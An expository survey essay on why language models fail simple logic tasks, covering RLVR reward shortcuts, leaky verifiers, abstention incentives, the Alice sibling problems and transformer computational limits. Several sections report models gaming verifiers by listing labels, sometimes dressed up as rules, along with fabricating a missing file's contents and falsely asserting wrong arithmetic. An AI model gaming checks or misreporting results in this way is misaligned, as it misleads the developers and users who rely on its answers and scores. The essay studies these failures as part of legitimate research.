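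The reversal curse was also discovered before it was explained. With hindsight it follows fairly directly from left-to-right training, but Berglund and colleagues had expected a good learner to pick up from ordinary text that facts tend to occur in both orders. The failures on the trivial puzzles were partly predictable. Anyone who accepted the second prediction in 2023 could have guessed that models would give the famous answer to an altered puzzle. But nobody could have worked out from it how often this would happen, or that Gemini 1.5 Pro would solve 17 of the 97 trivial versions and o3 would solve 72.

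## Failures traced to the rewards used to train reasoning models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the stage in which a verifier checks the model's answers, is easier to experiment on than pre-training. Researchers can train two copies of a model with different verifiers and see whether a failure appears in only one of them. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this with logic puzzles, after finding that several reasoning models passed such puzzles without solving them.

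### A rule or a list of labels

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a set of logic tasks about toy trains. Each task describes several trains and their cars, labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a minimal rule that explains the labels by the trains' attributes. In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. One good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car, which the model has to write as a short logic program:

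eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

A model can also just repeat the labels:

eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).

The same rule can be written in many ways, so a verifier usually runs the answer as a program on the trains in the task rather than comparing it with a stored solution. Let B be the description of the trains, E⁺ the eastbound trains and E⁻ the westbound ones. An answer H passes if B and H together imply that every train in E⁺ goes east, and do not imply this for any train in E⁻. Both the rule and the list pass, so the list is a reward shortcut, an output that passes the verifier without doing the intended task.

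To detect shortcuts, Helff and colleagues rerun the same answer on a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name but colours and other attributes stay the same.

| Answer | Original task: train0 red, train1 blue | Renamed task: t1 red, t2 blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red-car rule | train0 goes east, train1 does not: pass | t1 goes east, t2 does not: pass |
| List of labels | train0 goes east, train1 does not: pass | nothing follows about t1: fail |

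An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The test needs only the model's answer, so it works even if the developer publishes neither the weights nor the model's reasoning. However, the test detects only a dependence on names, so an answer that passes both checks may still be the wrong generalisation. For example, the rule "a train goes east if it has no blue car" also passes both, though it disagrees with the red-car rule about a train with a single green car.

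### Which models took the shortcut

Helff and colleagues gave the models 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty and took one answer per task. The models they class as trained without RLVR took no shortcuts at all. These were four models from the GPT-4 family, the chat version of GPT-5, and three Ministral models from the French company Mistral. GPT-5-mini took 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 shortcuts fell in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. (The detailed results add up to 83, 41 and 459 instead of 84, 40 and 458, which changes nothing.)

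GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model tested, took about three quarters of the shortcuts. But the concentration on hard tasks doesn't depend on that model, since GPT-5-mini at high effort took 1 shortcut in the easier half of the tasks and 82 in the harder half.

Helff and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it passes the renamed check, so adding the shortcuts to the correct answers gives the score each model would have had under the lenient check. The results for the 250 hardest tasks follow.

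| Model | Found a rule | Took a shortcut | Would pass the lenient check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

A tester with only the lenient check would rank GPT-5-nano first, although it found a rule for almost none of these tasks.

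More reasoning effort helped GPT-5-mini find real rules, but it also made the model take the shortcut more often when it found none. On the hardest tasks for which it had no rule, the rate of shortcuts rose from about 9% at medium effort to 42% at high effort.

Some shortcuts were plain lists of eastbound trains. Others were written as rules whose conditions named individual cars, such as a rule that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or another named car, up to car10_1. Helff and colleagues find the second form more worrying because it looks like a valid rule and suggests pressure to conceal the shortcut. But the prompt asks for a rule, so a model that has only a list may put it into that format without any tendency to hide it.

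They also say that the behaviour is "not a failure of understanding". GPT-5-mini at high effort found a rule for all or very nearly all of the tasks in the easier half, so it evidently can induce rules. But nobody knows whether it could have found the rules it failed to give on the hard tasks. If it couldn't, the reward may explain why it wrote a list instead of a wrong rule, but not why it missed the right one.

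The comparison between models has other weaknesses. All the tasks come from one benchmark, and Helff and colleagues could observe the OpenAI models only from outside, so they had to presume which of these had gone through RLVR. The models with and without RLVR also differ in many other ways. GPT-4o wrote about 0.3 million tokens over the whole benchmark and GPT-5-mini at high effort wrote 13.1 million, while only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid programs. The division between the groups is also imperfect, because two openly documented models with RLVR, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, took no shortcuts either, although OLMo 3.1, which had a longer run of RLVR, took 13 shortcuts.

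### Two copies, two verifiers

The controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. Helff and colleagues took Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model with 7 billion parameters already tuned on instructions and preferences, and trained two copies on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. The only difference was that one copy received its reward from the lenient verifier and the other from the verifier that renames the objects. During both runs, the researchers recorded the score out of 10 under each check.

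In the copy trained with the lenient verifier, the lenient and strict scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the lenient score kept rising while the strict one levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the copy trained with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

This is better evidence about cause than any comparison of finished models, since the two copies differed only in their reward. The lenient verifier gives a list and a rule the same score, so its reward does not determine which of them a perfect learner would write. The strict verifier removes that ambiguity, and the shortcut did not appear when it was used. A gap near zero means only that the second copy did not earn rewards by listing labels. It could still be bad at finding rules.

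The experiment used one run with each verifier, on a fairly small model. It shows only that a lenient reward on these puzzles can produce shortcuts on them. GPT-5-mini may have learned to take shortcuts from quite different tasks, such as programming problems with weak tests, and nobody outside OpenAI can check.

### A leaky reward that did little harm

Weak tests are common in programming, where a verifier usually runs a program on a few inputs and accepts it if the outputs are right. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied what happens when developers train on such tests without strengthening them. He preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before the data existed.

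The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Another project had written about a hundred extra tests per problem. Zhang trained five pairs of copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems for 400 steps, using the original tests to reward one copy in each pair and the extra tests to reward the other. He then used the extra tests to score all the copies on problems they had not seen.

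The copies trained on the weak tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward during training. On the new problems they did only 0.2 points worse, and a true difference of more than 0.75 points is unlikely. About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the weak tests failed the extra tests, and this share was as high in the first steps as in the last. Results were similar for two more small models. Runs of 800 steps showed no growth in the share either, although for one of the two models those runs could easily have missed a modest rise.

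Some programs that fail the extra tests are correct, because the extra tests have faults of their own. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases for the main model and found real bugs in about 48%. The weak tests therefore rewarded wrong programs, but training did not make the model write them more often.

This conflicts with the experiment on trains, where the shortcut did grow. The length of training is unlikely to explain the difference, because Helff and colleagues saw the gap appear within 500 steps. Model size may matter, because Zhang's models were much smaller. A more specific explanation is that listing the labels works on every train puzzle, so a reward for it on one puzzle makes it more likely on all the others. The wrong programs had no such trick in common, so a reward for one accidental bug teaches a model little that it can use on other problems. On the problem that contributed most of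 the wrong programs, all 55 confirmed bugs were in different programs, and Zhang found no sign of code written to exploit the tests.

### When accepted errors take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, offer a theory that allows for both outcomes. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume that the verifier never rejects a right answer, so the probability of a right answer is p(1 − q). Training increases p, which is the average reward, and nothing in the objective refers to q. The probability of a right answer changes over time at the rate

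(1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt.

The first term is the gain from more accepted answers, and the second is the loss from a growing share of errors among them. In a hypothetical example, training raises p from 50% to 80% and q from 20% to 60%. The reward rises by more than half, but the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 32%.

Whether q grows depends on how the three groups of answers are related inside the network. Write s_G for the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the log probability of right answers, and s_H and s_N for the corresponding directions for accepted errors and rejected answers. Under an idealised form of training without random sampling, q grows exactly when

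(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected answers also favour accepted errors over right answers. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because more of the training goes to errors that are already common.

In a simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of errors. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout the recorded training.

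Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model that had to replace a row of digits according to given rules, while the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong in the rest. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the responses were right and 30% were wrong but passed the verifier. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were right. Because fine-tuning had already taught the model to make such errors, the experiment shows how reinforcement learning amplifies them but doesn't show how a model would discover them.

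Zhang's result fits the simulation that starts with few errors. The train experiment is harder to fit because the gap was close to zero for the first 250 steps. With q that small, the second term almost vanishes, so the theory implies that the growth began with a positive first term, meaning that learning to write better rules also made lists more likely. Neither study measured these directions, so this is only a prediction.

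The theory also implies that no analysis of the training record alone can reveal that accepted answers are wrong. Suppose that one developer wants rules, another is content with lists, and both use the lenient verifier. Their training records would look identical because the verifier would accept and reject the same answers in both cases. The developer who wants rules needs outside information to detect wrong answers, such as the renaming test or a person who checks a sample. In the digit task, correcting the training with checks on a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of right answers to 95.2%.

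### Gaming outside logic puzzles

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured gaming in eight settings and found that it increased after reinforcement learning, which agrees with the results of Helff and colleagues. The increase averaged 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. The training of all these models included programming problems, so the difference could arise because the tendency is strongest on tasks similar to those that rewarded it. It could also arise because training mainly made the models better programmers.

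The two studies' results differ more on reasoning effort. On the train puzzles, GPT-5-mini took shortcuts much more often as effort increased. Across the eight settings, all six models whose effort could be varied gamed more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and each had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. Two Claude models gamed at least as much without reasoning as with it. The effect of effort was largest for OpenAI's models. Helff and colleagues varied effort only for GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, so their result may not hold for models from other developers.

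The OLMo 3 results are another reason not to treat gaming as one general trait. The 32-billion-parameter version gamed the scoring about a third more often after preference tuning and reinforcement learning in the seven settings where researchers tested it, but the OLMo 3 model of that size took no shortcuts on the train problems.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. Only the first would be a specification error in the verifier. Their models were already trained, so separating the two causes would require retraining those models with a corrected reward, as Helff and colleagues did for one task.

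As one countermeasure, in the test where a file was empty and models made up its contents, the researchers told models to skip any task they could not solve. Made-up answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%. Some of the fabrication apparently happened because the models had no accepted way to decline, which points to another fault in ordinary rewards.

### Why a guess is never worse

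Most verifiers and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work out what this rewards. Let c be the probability that the model's best answer is right. If it answers, its expected score is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c,

and if it abstains, the score is 0. Since c cannot be negative, answering is never worse, and it is better whenever there is any chance of being right. A model that has no idea which of four options is correct expects 0.25 points from a guess. The zeros themselves don't matter. If a wrong answer and an abstention both cost a point, guessing still pays, because the two remain equal.

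Now let a wrong answer cost k points while an abstention still scores 0. The expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)k, which is above 0 only if

c > k / (1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer, k | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a blind guess among four options has an expected score of −0.5. To set a confidence threshold t, a tester makes the penalty t/(1 − t). For t = 75%, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. They propose stating the threshold in the question so that one model can adapt to different requirements. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) applies the same idea directly to training, with rewards that let a developer set the confidence below which abstaining has a higher expected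 reward than answering.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for admitting ignorance, though perhaps less than for a passable answer with invented details. A benchmark does not change a model's weights, so it can encourage guessing only if developers use its scores to choose models and training methods. In RLVR, the incentive to guess is direct whenever the verifier gives no reward for abstaining.

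The calculation describes how a test-taker should act to get the highest score, but it does not establish that training produces such a test-taker. Logic tasks also require distinguishing two reasons for not answering. If a problem lacks a necessary premise, "this can't be determined" is the correct conclusion, and a verifier can reward it like any other correct answer if the training set includes such problems. If the problem has a solution that the model can't find, abstaining is second best to solving it, and can score better than guessing only if wrong answers score less than abstentions.

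### Problems without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The researchers made some of these from existing mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. A word problem about a shop's sales, for example, might keep only "How much did the shop earn?". Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at detecting that something was missing.

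They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which they were built. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science, where their training had made them stronger. Many answers filled in the missing information and gave a definite result, even when the preceding reasoning had expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but do not indicate this in their answers. These models therefore have some of the competence the task requires, but their answers do not show it.

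The two reasoning models are poor evidence that the reward for guessing caused the 24%, because both learned by imitating reasoning that other models had written, not through RLVR of their own. If their examples nearly always ended in a definite answer, imitation alone could have taught them to give one. Tülu 3 allows a more direct comparison because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its post-training as a whole improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing context, and that the RLVR stage made abstention worse. The effect of RLVR matches the calculation's prediction, but it was measured in only one model, and the judge's classifications of the answers matched people's only 88% of the time.

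### Problems that are too hard

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used Countdown for problems that have a solution. In Countdown, the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and more numbers make the puzzle harder. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. It tried several combinations, then presented an expression that equals 0.6 and claimed that it equals 0.3. Without special instructions, the five models in the first part of the study almost never gave up, at any level of difficulty. An instruction to admit defeat helped some of them, but not gpt-oss-120b.

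Guan and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models with different rewards, which tests the guessing calculation. Their standard scheme gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, so the penalty for refusing was the same as for an error. A second scheme gave 0 for a refusal, which by the formula should make the model answer only when it is more than 50% confident. The table shows how often each model solved the Countdown problems and, among those it did not solve, how often it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing.

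| | Qwen3-8B: solved | Qwen3-8B: wrong when unsolved | Qwen3-14B: solved | Qwen3-14B: wrong when unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60% | 66% | 63% | 79% |
| Refusal scored like an error | 64% | 99% | 56% | 95% |
| Refusal scored 0, error −1 | 63% | 99% | 68% | 23% |
| Refusal scored 0, plus examples of refusals | 61% | 7% | 67% | 1% |

Both models refused before training but almost stopped refusing when trained under the standard scheme. This is the clearest evidence that a reward of this kind teaches models to guess. The improved reward worked for the larger model but had no effect on the smaller one.

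For the last row, Guan and colleagues took each failed attempt, replaced its ending with a refusal and a short account of what the model had tried, and added the result to the training data with a reward of 0. Both models then learned to refuse. This behavior carried over only partly to Sudoku, which was not in the training. The models still gave wrong answers to 43% and 36% of the puzzles they did not solve, down from 89% and 80%.

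### Why one model finds the shortcut and another does not

A reward explains why training reinforces a shortcut or a guess, but arguably the more interesting question is why a particular model came to produce it. RLVR can reinforce only what the model writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training draws 500 answers per step, or 125,000 in 250 steps. A shortcut that the model writes once in 10,000 answers will appear about a dozen times and be rewarded. A shortcut that it writes once in 10 million answers has only about a 1% chance of appearing at all, and the fault in the verifier has no effect until it does.

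The evidence supports the objection. Zhang sampled from his models before any RLVR and found that they already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs that the weak tests later rewarded, so the reward in his experiment mostly selected existing errors rather than creating new ones. OLMo 3.1 trained for longer than OLMo 3, which may have given it more chances to come across the list of labels, though the two also differ in the state of the network from which the extra training began. OpenAI probably trained the GPT-5 models with similar rewards. If so, the rewards can't explain why GPT-5-nano listed labels on most of the hardest tasks and GPT-5 did so on only one.

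The reward still matters. In the controlled experiment on trains, both copies began with the same tendencies and the same chance of finding the list. Only the copy with the lenient verifier came to depend on it, so the verifier explains the difference between them. A developer can therefore remove the shortcut without knowing how the model would have found it.

Correcting the reward was not always enough to teach a model to refuse. Guan and colleagues attribute the smaller Qwen model's failure to a lack of examples, since a model that almost never refuses during training never learns that refusing scores better than an error. Their last experiment supports this explanation, because adding refusals solved the problem, but the explanation is incomplete. Before training, the smaller model refused 14% of the Countdown problems in their test and the larger one 8%, yet it was the larger model that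 learned from the corrected reward. Since both models received the same reward on the same kind of problem, the difference must come from the networks or their earlier training.

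## Failures attributed to the network itself

The reward that taught the larger Qwen model to refuse had no effect on the smaller one, so something other than the reward prevented the smaller model from learning to refuse. Some researchers similarly suspect that many simple logic failures are network limits, meaning failures that come from what a network can compute or learn, whatever objective it is trained on. Nearly all large language models share one design, the transformer. If the limit lies in that design, better training text and stricter verifiers will not remove it.

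### The Alice problems

Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is 5, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, and the number of brothers doesn't matter. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) put this question to leading language models in *Alice in Wonderland*, and most of the models usually got it wrong. Song and colleagues reprint a typical answer, which gives the brother "the same number of sisters as Alice has" and then adds that the model has double-checked its reasoning.

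The researchers wrote four versions that differ in ways that should make no difference to the solver.

| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4 answered each version 60 times. It was almost never right on version 3 and almost always right on version 4, whether the prompt told it to think carefully or to give only the number. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), the journal version of the study, reports that, averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. All the other ordinary models were below 40%, and some, such as Command R+, never gave a right answer. A majority vote over many attempts would not help on the versions with low scores, because the most frequent answer to them is wrong.

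The versions differ in word order as well as in their numbers. Versions 2 and 3 mention the sisters first, and versions 1 and 4 mention the brothers first. This doesn't affect the logic either, but it means the gap between versions 3 and 4 could come from the word order, the numbers or both.

To find out which part of the task caused the failures, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the sentence about Alice's brothers and sisters and changed the question.

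| Question | Right answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Knowing that sisters share their brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Adding the two numbers |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

Models that scored close to zero on the original did well on all three controls, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The last control is the closest match. With 4 sisters and 1 brother, it uses the same facts as version 3 and has the same answer. A model that counts five girls in the control but gives the brother four sisters in the original has read the numbers correctly, taken Alice for a girl and added one. It has failed only to consider the family from the brother's perspective. However, the control's phrase "in total" suggests addition, and nothing in the original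 question does.

Reasoning models did better. The original question had been public since May 2024, so the researchers tested these models on less exposed variants. In one, Alice has male and female friends instead of siblings, and the question is how many female friends her male friend has. The table compares scores on this variant with scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

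| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends variant |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 53% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70% | 54% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 73% | 0.3% |

The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and the other openly available reasoning models still varied strongly from one set of numbers to another. Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, varied little and averaged above 70% on three variants, but outsiders can't check whether their training included similar problems. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, also found that models with 32 billion parameters trained to imitate written reasoning far outperformed the largest ordinary models on Alice problems, but their scores still fluctuated.

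The newest commercial model in the journal version is o3-mini, from January 2025. The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from a different kind of question. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles that need an inventive answer with versions that have the trick removed, which resemble the trivial puzzles of Malek and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 99% of the original riddles but only 30% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% and 91%, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved only 48% of the altered ones. It is hard to blame the design these models share for a failure that Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoids.

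### From many failures to one cause

The argument from the Alice results to a network limit has three premises.

1. The question is clear and has one right answer.
2. Models can carry out each part of the task separately.
3. Models from many different developers fail at the whole.

Nezhurina and colleagues diagnose a deficit in generalisation, meaning that a model doesn't recognise the same problem when the numbers change. They do not go as far as the conclusion that the cause lies in the networks and not in how anyone specified the task. They also say explicitly that they do not conclude that reasoning is absent. When the better models answered correctly, their reasoning was mostly correct as well.

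*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that the failure comes from the architecture. It says the solver has to treat Alice first as the girl who has a brother, and then as one of that brother's sisters. It argues that the architecture gives a model no reliable way to make this switch, so the model falls back on memorised patterns that run in one direction. It discusses the reversal curse in the same terms, but that comparison weakens its case, because changes to the training text or objective reduce the reversal curse.

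A more careful form of the argument appears in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a 2025 post about sliding puzzles and other simple tasks. It grants that models could easily do these tasks after training on them, but argues that all their other training did not carry over, which makes it doubtful that such an architecture can handle anything new. This version concerns what networks learn, so a model that succeeds after special training does not refute it.

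The first premise is fairly well supported. Alice's brother could be a half-brother with other sisters, but scores also fluctuated on the variant about friends, which states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. The controls support the second premise, apart from the hint in the phrase "in total".

The third premise is true of the models of 2024, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. Those model families all used the transformer design and the same pre-training objective, learned from much of the same web text, and went through similar post-training. If they all fail, any of these shared features could be responsible, and testing a tenth family with the same features would not show which one. A useful comparison would hold the network fixed and change the training, or the reverse.

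Some of the Alice results come close to such a comparison. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B and s1.1-32B both started from Qwen 2.5 models of the same size, and both learned to reason from examples that other models had written. On the friends variant, R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B scored 0.3% and s1.1-32B scored 70%, so the network design doesn't make the failure inevitable. The 0.3% may also be peculiar to that model, since the Llama model in the same series reached 54%. DeepSeek-R1 is another case. Its developers made it by further training DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that reasoning models strongly outperformed on these problems.

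### What leaked test questions can hide

Nezhurina and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in June 2024, a month after they published the Alice problem. The model solved all four versions almost every time, and it also solved a version with Bob in place of Alice. They then tested it on a variant that they had not yet published when the model was released. In one version of this variant, Alice has 3 sisters, her brother Bob has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, including Bob. The model's scores collapsed on questions of this form.

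They suspected that the published problem had leaked into the model's training data. To see whether a leak could have this effect, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored close to zero, on examples generated from the original template, mixed with ordinary instructions. The fine-tuned model solved most versions of the original almost every time and did well on the version with Bob, but still did badly on the variant with both children.

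This shows that a leak could produce the pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not that it did. The problem was published only about a month before the model was released, so the data would have had to enter late in training. The experiment is more informative about the cause of the original failure. The same 8-billion-parameter network went from near zero to near 100% with no change to its design, so it had been able to represent a solution all along.

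The fine-tuned network did not carry the solution over to a close relative of the problem. The training examples are consistent with more than one rule. One is to take the stated number of sisters or brothers and add the person whose siblings they are, which also solves the new variant, where Bob joins his 6 brothers. Some rule tied to the wording of the template may fit the examples equally well. Judged by how a perfect learner would answer, this is underspecification. But of the rules that fit, the network learned a narrow one. If transformers did this whatever examples they were trained on, it would be a network limit of the kind the 2025 post describes, but one fine-tuning run on one template is far from enough to establish that.

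### What one pass through a transformer can compute

Mathematical results are stronger evidence of network limits than any survey of failing models. They concern what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights, so they don't depend on the objective or the training text.

A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions and then processes it. All positions do this at the same time, which makes training fast but also means that the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent operations can be, however long the question is.

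Suppose a question describes five different cups in a row and a list of n swaps, and asks for the final order. Applying the swaps one at a time takes n steps. Combining neighbouring swaps, then neighbouring pairs of swaps, and so on takes fewer rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with n. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute anything a transformer with limited numerical precision computes in one pass. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved it, that such circuits can't find the final order for every n. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer of this kind can do so in one pass.

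Written reasoning loosens this limit. If a model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, the next pass can start from that line and carry out only one more swap. With L layers and t written tokens, the longest possible chain of operations grows from about L to about L × t. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a transformer can solve problems like the cups in a number of written steps proportional to the length of the question. If the number of steps may grow as a polynomial in that length, suitably idealised transformers can solve every problem that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. Guhao Feng and colleagues proved, in a related result, that a network of constant size can solve arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations step by step. Under a similar unproved assumption, a network that had to answer at once would need to grow faster than any polynomial.

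A theorem of this kind identifies a network limit without any experiment, but it applies only when problems can be arbitrarily long and the model must answer immediately or after too few written steps. It doesn't apply to the Alice problem, where the numbers go up to 7 and a network could store the answers for all 49 combinations of brothers and sisters in a table. GPT-4 also had room to write out its reasoning, and models managed the same arithmetic in the question about girls.

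Exact bounds for particular networks are harder to obtain. Binghui Peng and his colleagues studied tasks that combine facts, such as finding the birthplace of someone's father from a list of fathers and a list of birthplaces. They proved that a single-layer transformer can't solve such a task if it has fewer parameters than the number of bits needed to represent the questions. Modern language models have dozens of layers, and Peng told Quanta Magazine, "It's not easy to extend our proof." His team used a different approach for larger transformers.

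### A solution that training does not find

Training may not find weights that solve a problem, even when a proof shows that such weights exist. It starts with random weights and improves them in small steps, and it may stall at weights that predict most of each answer correctly without finding the full method. Saying that a network can't solve a problem can therefore mean either that no weights would solve it or that the usual training doesn't find the weights that would.

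In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues made multiplication a standard test, together with logic-grid puzzles and a programming exercise, because each can be made larger by adding steps of the same kind. The accuracy of the models of that time fell towards zero as the number of steps grew. GPT-3, fine-tuned on a large number of multiplications, did well on the sizes it had trained on and poorly on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues proposed that the models matched pieces of calculation they had seen before instead of learning the general procedure. They also pointed out that small errors compound over many steps, which by itself lowers accuracy. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k steps are correct with probability p^k.

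The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* describes a later experiment with a network small enough to inspect. A transformer with two layers failed completely at multiplication after standard training. The researchers then added one task to the training, which was to predict the running sum that a person would carry from one digit to the next. The model reached 99% accuracy with the same two layers and without writing out any steps. The researchers found that it used a tree-like pattern of attention to store products of digits and retrieve them later, similar to the pattern in a model that had learned multiplication by another method.

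So two layers were enough to compute the answer, and the original failure was a failure to learn. Changing the objective removed the failure, but that does not mean the old objective was at fault. It already rewarded the right product and penalised every wrong one, so a perfect learner would have multiplied correctly. The extra target made a solution easier to find without changing what counted as a solution. Developers can therefore fix a limit of the network, at least one in learning, by changing the objective.

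Reasoning models and tools have since removed much of the difficulty with long calculations, but models without tools still fail at exact work over many steps, as the Tower of Hanoi puzzles and the logical circuits showed. Those tests don't establish whether a model fails because it has to combine many steps or because it has more text to keep track of.

### The same ordering rule with more names

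Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a test in which the problem grows while the knowledge it requires stays the same. The model reads a shuffled list of statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", that together put n people in a line. It then has to say whether one of the two people at the ends is in front of the other. The same ordering rule applies to four people and to 1,000. Jiang and Zhai doubled n repeatedly from 4 to 1,024, with 200 lines at each size and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

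They asked each question twice. In the second version they turned some of the statements round, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", and reshuffled the list. A model that applies the rule should get both right. In their terms, R is the share of pairs with two right answers, D the share with two wrong ones and U the share with exactly one right, so that

R + D + U = 1 and average accuracy = R + U/2.

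Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that solves some lines reliably from one that solves different lines depending on the wording. The table gives the figures for GPT-4.1.

| | 4 names | 1,024 names |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right, R | 97.0% | 56.8% |
| Exactly one right, U | 2.5% | 32.7% |
| Both wrong, D | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Average accuracy | 98.3% | 73.1% |

At 1,024 names, two independent answers that were each right 73.1% of the time would both be right in about 53% of pairs. GPT-4.1 got both right only slightly more often, so on the longest lines a right answer to one version is little evidence that it will get the other right.

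Jiang and Zhai warn against reading these results as a limit on how many inferences a model can chain together. The people in the question always stand at the two ends, and the person at the front appears in only one statement. If that statement puts Amy in front of Bob, Amy must be first, so a solver who has noticed this pattern can answer without reading the other 1,022 statements. The task never requires a long chain, so the theorems on fixed depth do not explain the failures. A model may instead have trouble finding the right statement in a long text, or with the word "behind".

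Wording affected accuracy. When the same lines were described as running from left to right instead of front to back, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version, averaged over all sizes, fell from 93% to 71%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81% to 86%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left-right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. A limit on the depth of computation would not depend on which pair of words described the line. A bias tied to particular words looks more like something the models learned from text, although Jiang and Zhai did not trace it to any.

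The main tests used models without extended reasoning. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also varied the reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Original, 4–1,024 names | Reworded, 4–1,024 names | Original, 2,048 names | Reworded, 2,048 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% | 67% | 68% |
| Low | 98% | 97% | 65% | 53% |
| Medium | 99% | 99% | 85% | 62% |
| High | 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 65% |

High effort removed nearly all errors on questions with up to 1,024 names. At 2,048 names, many errors returned, although no answer was cut off by the length limit. But the 2,048-name questions also used a different mixture of wordings, so their length may not have caused the increase in errors.

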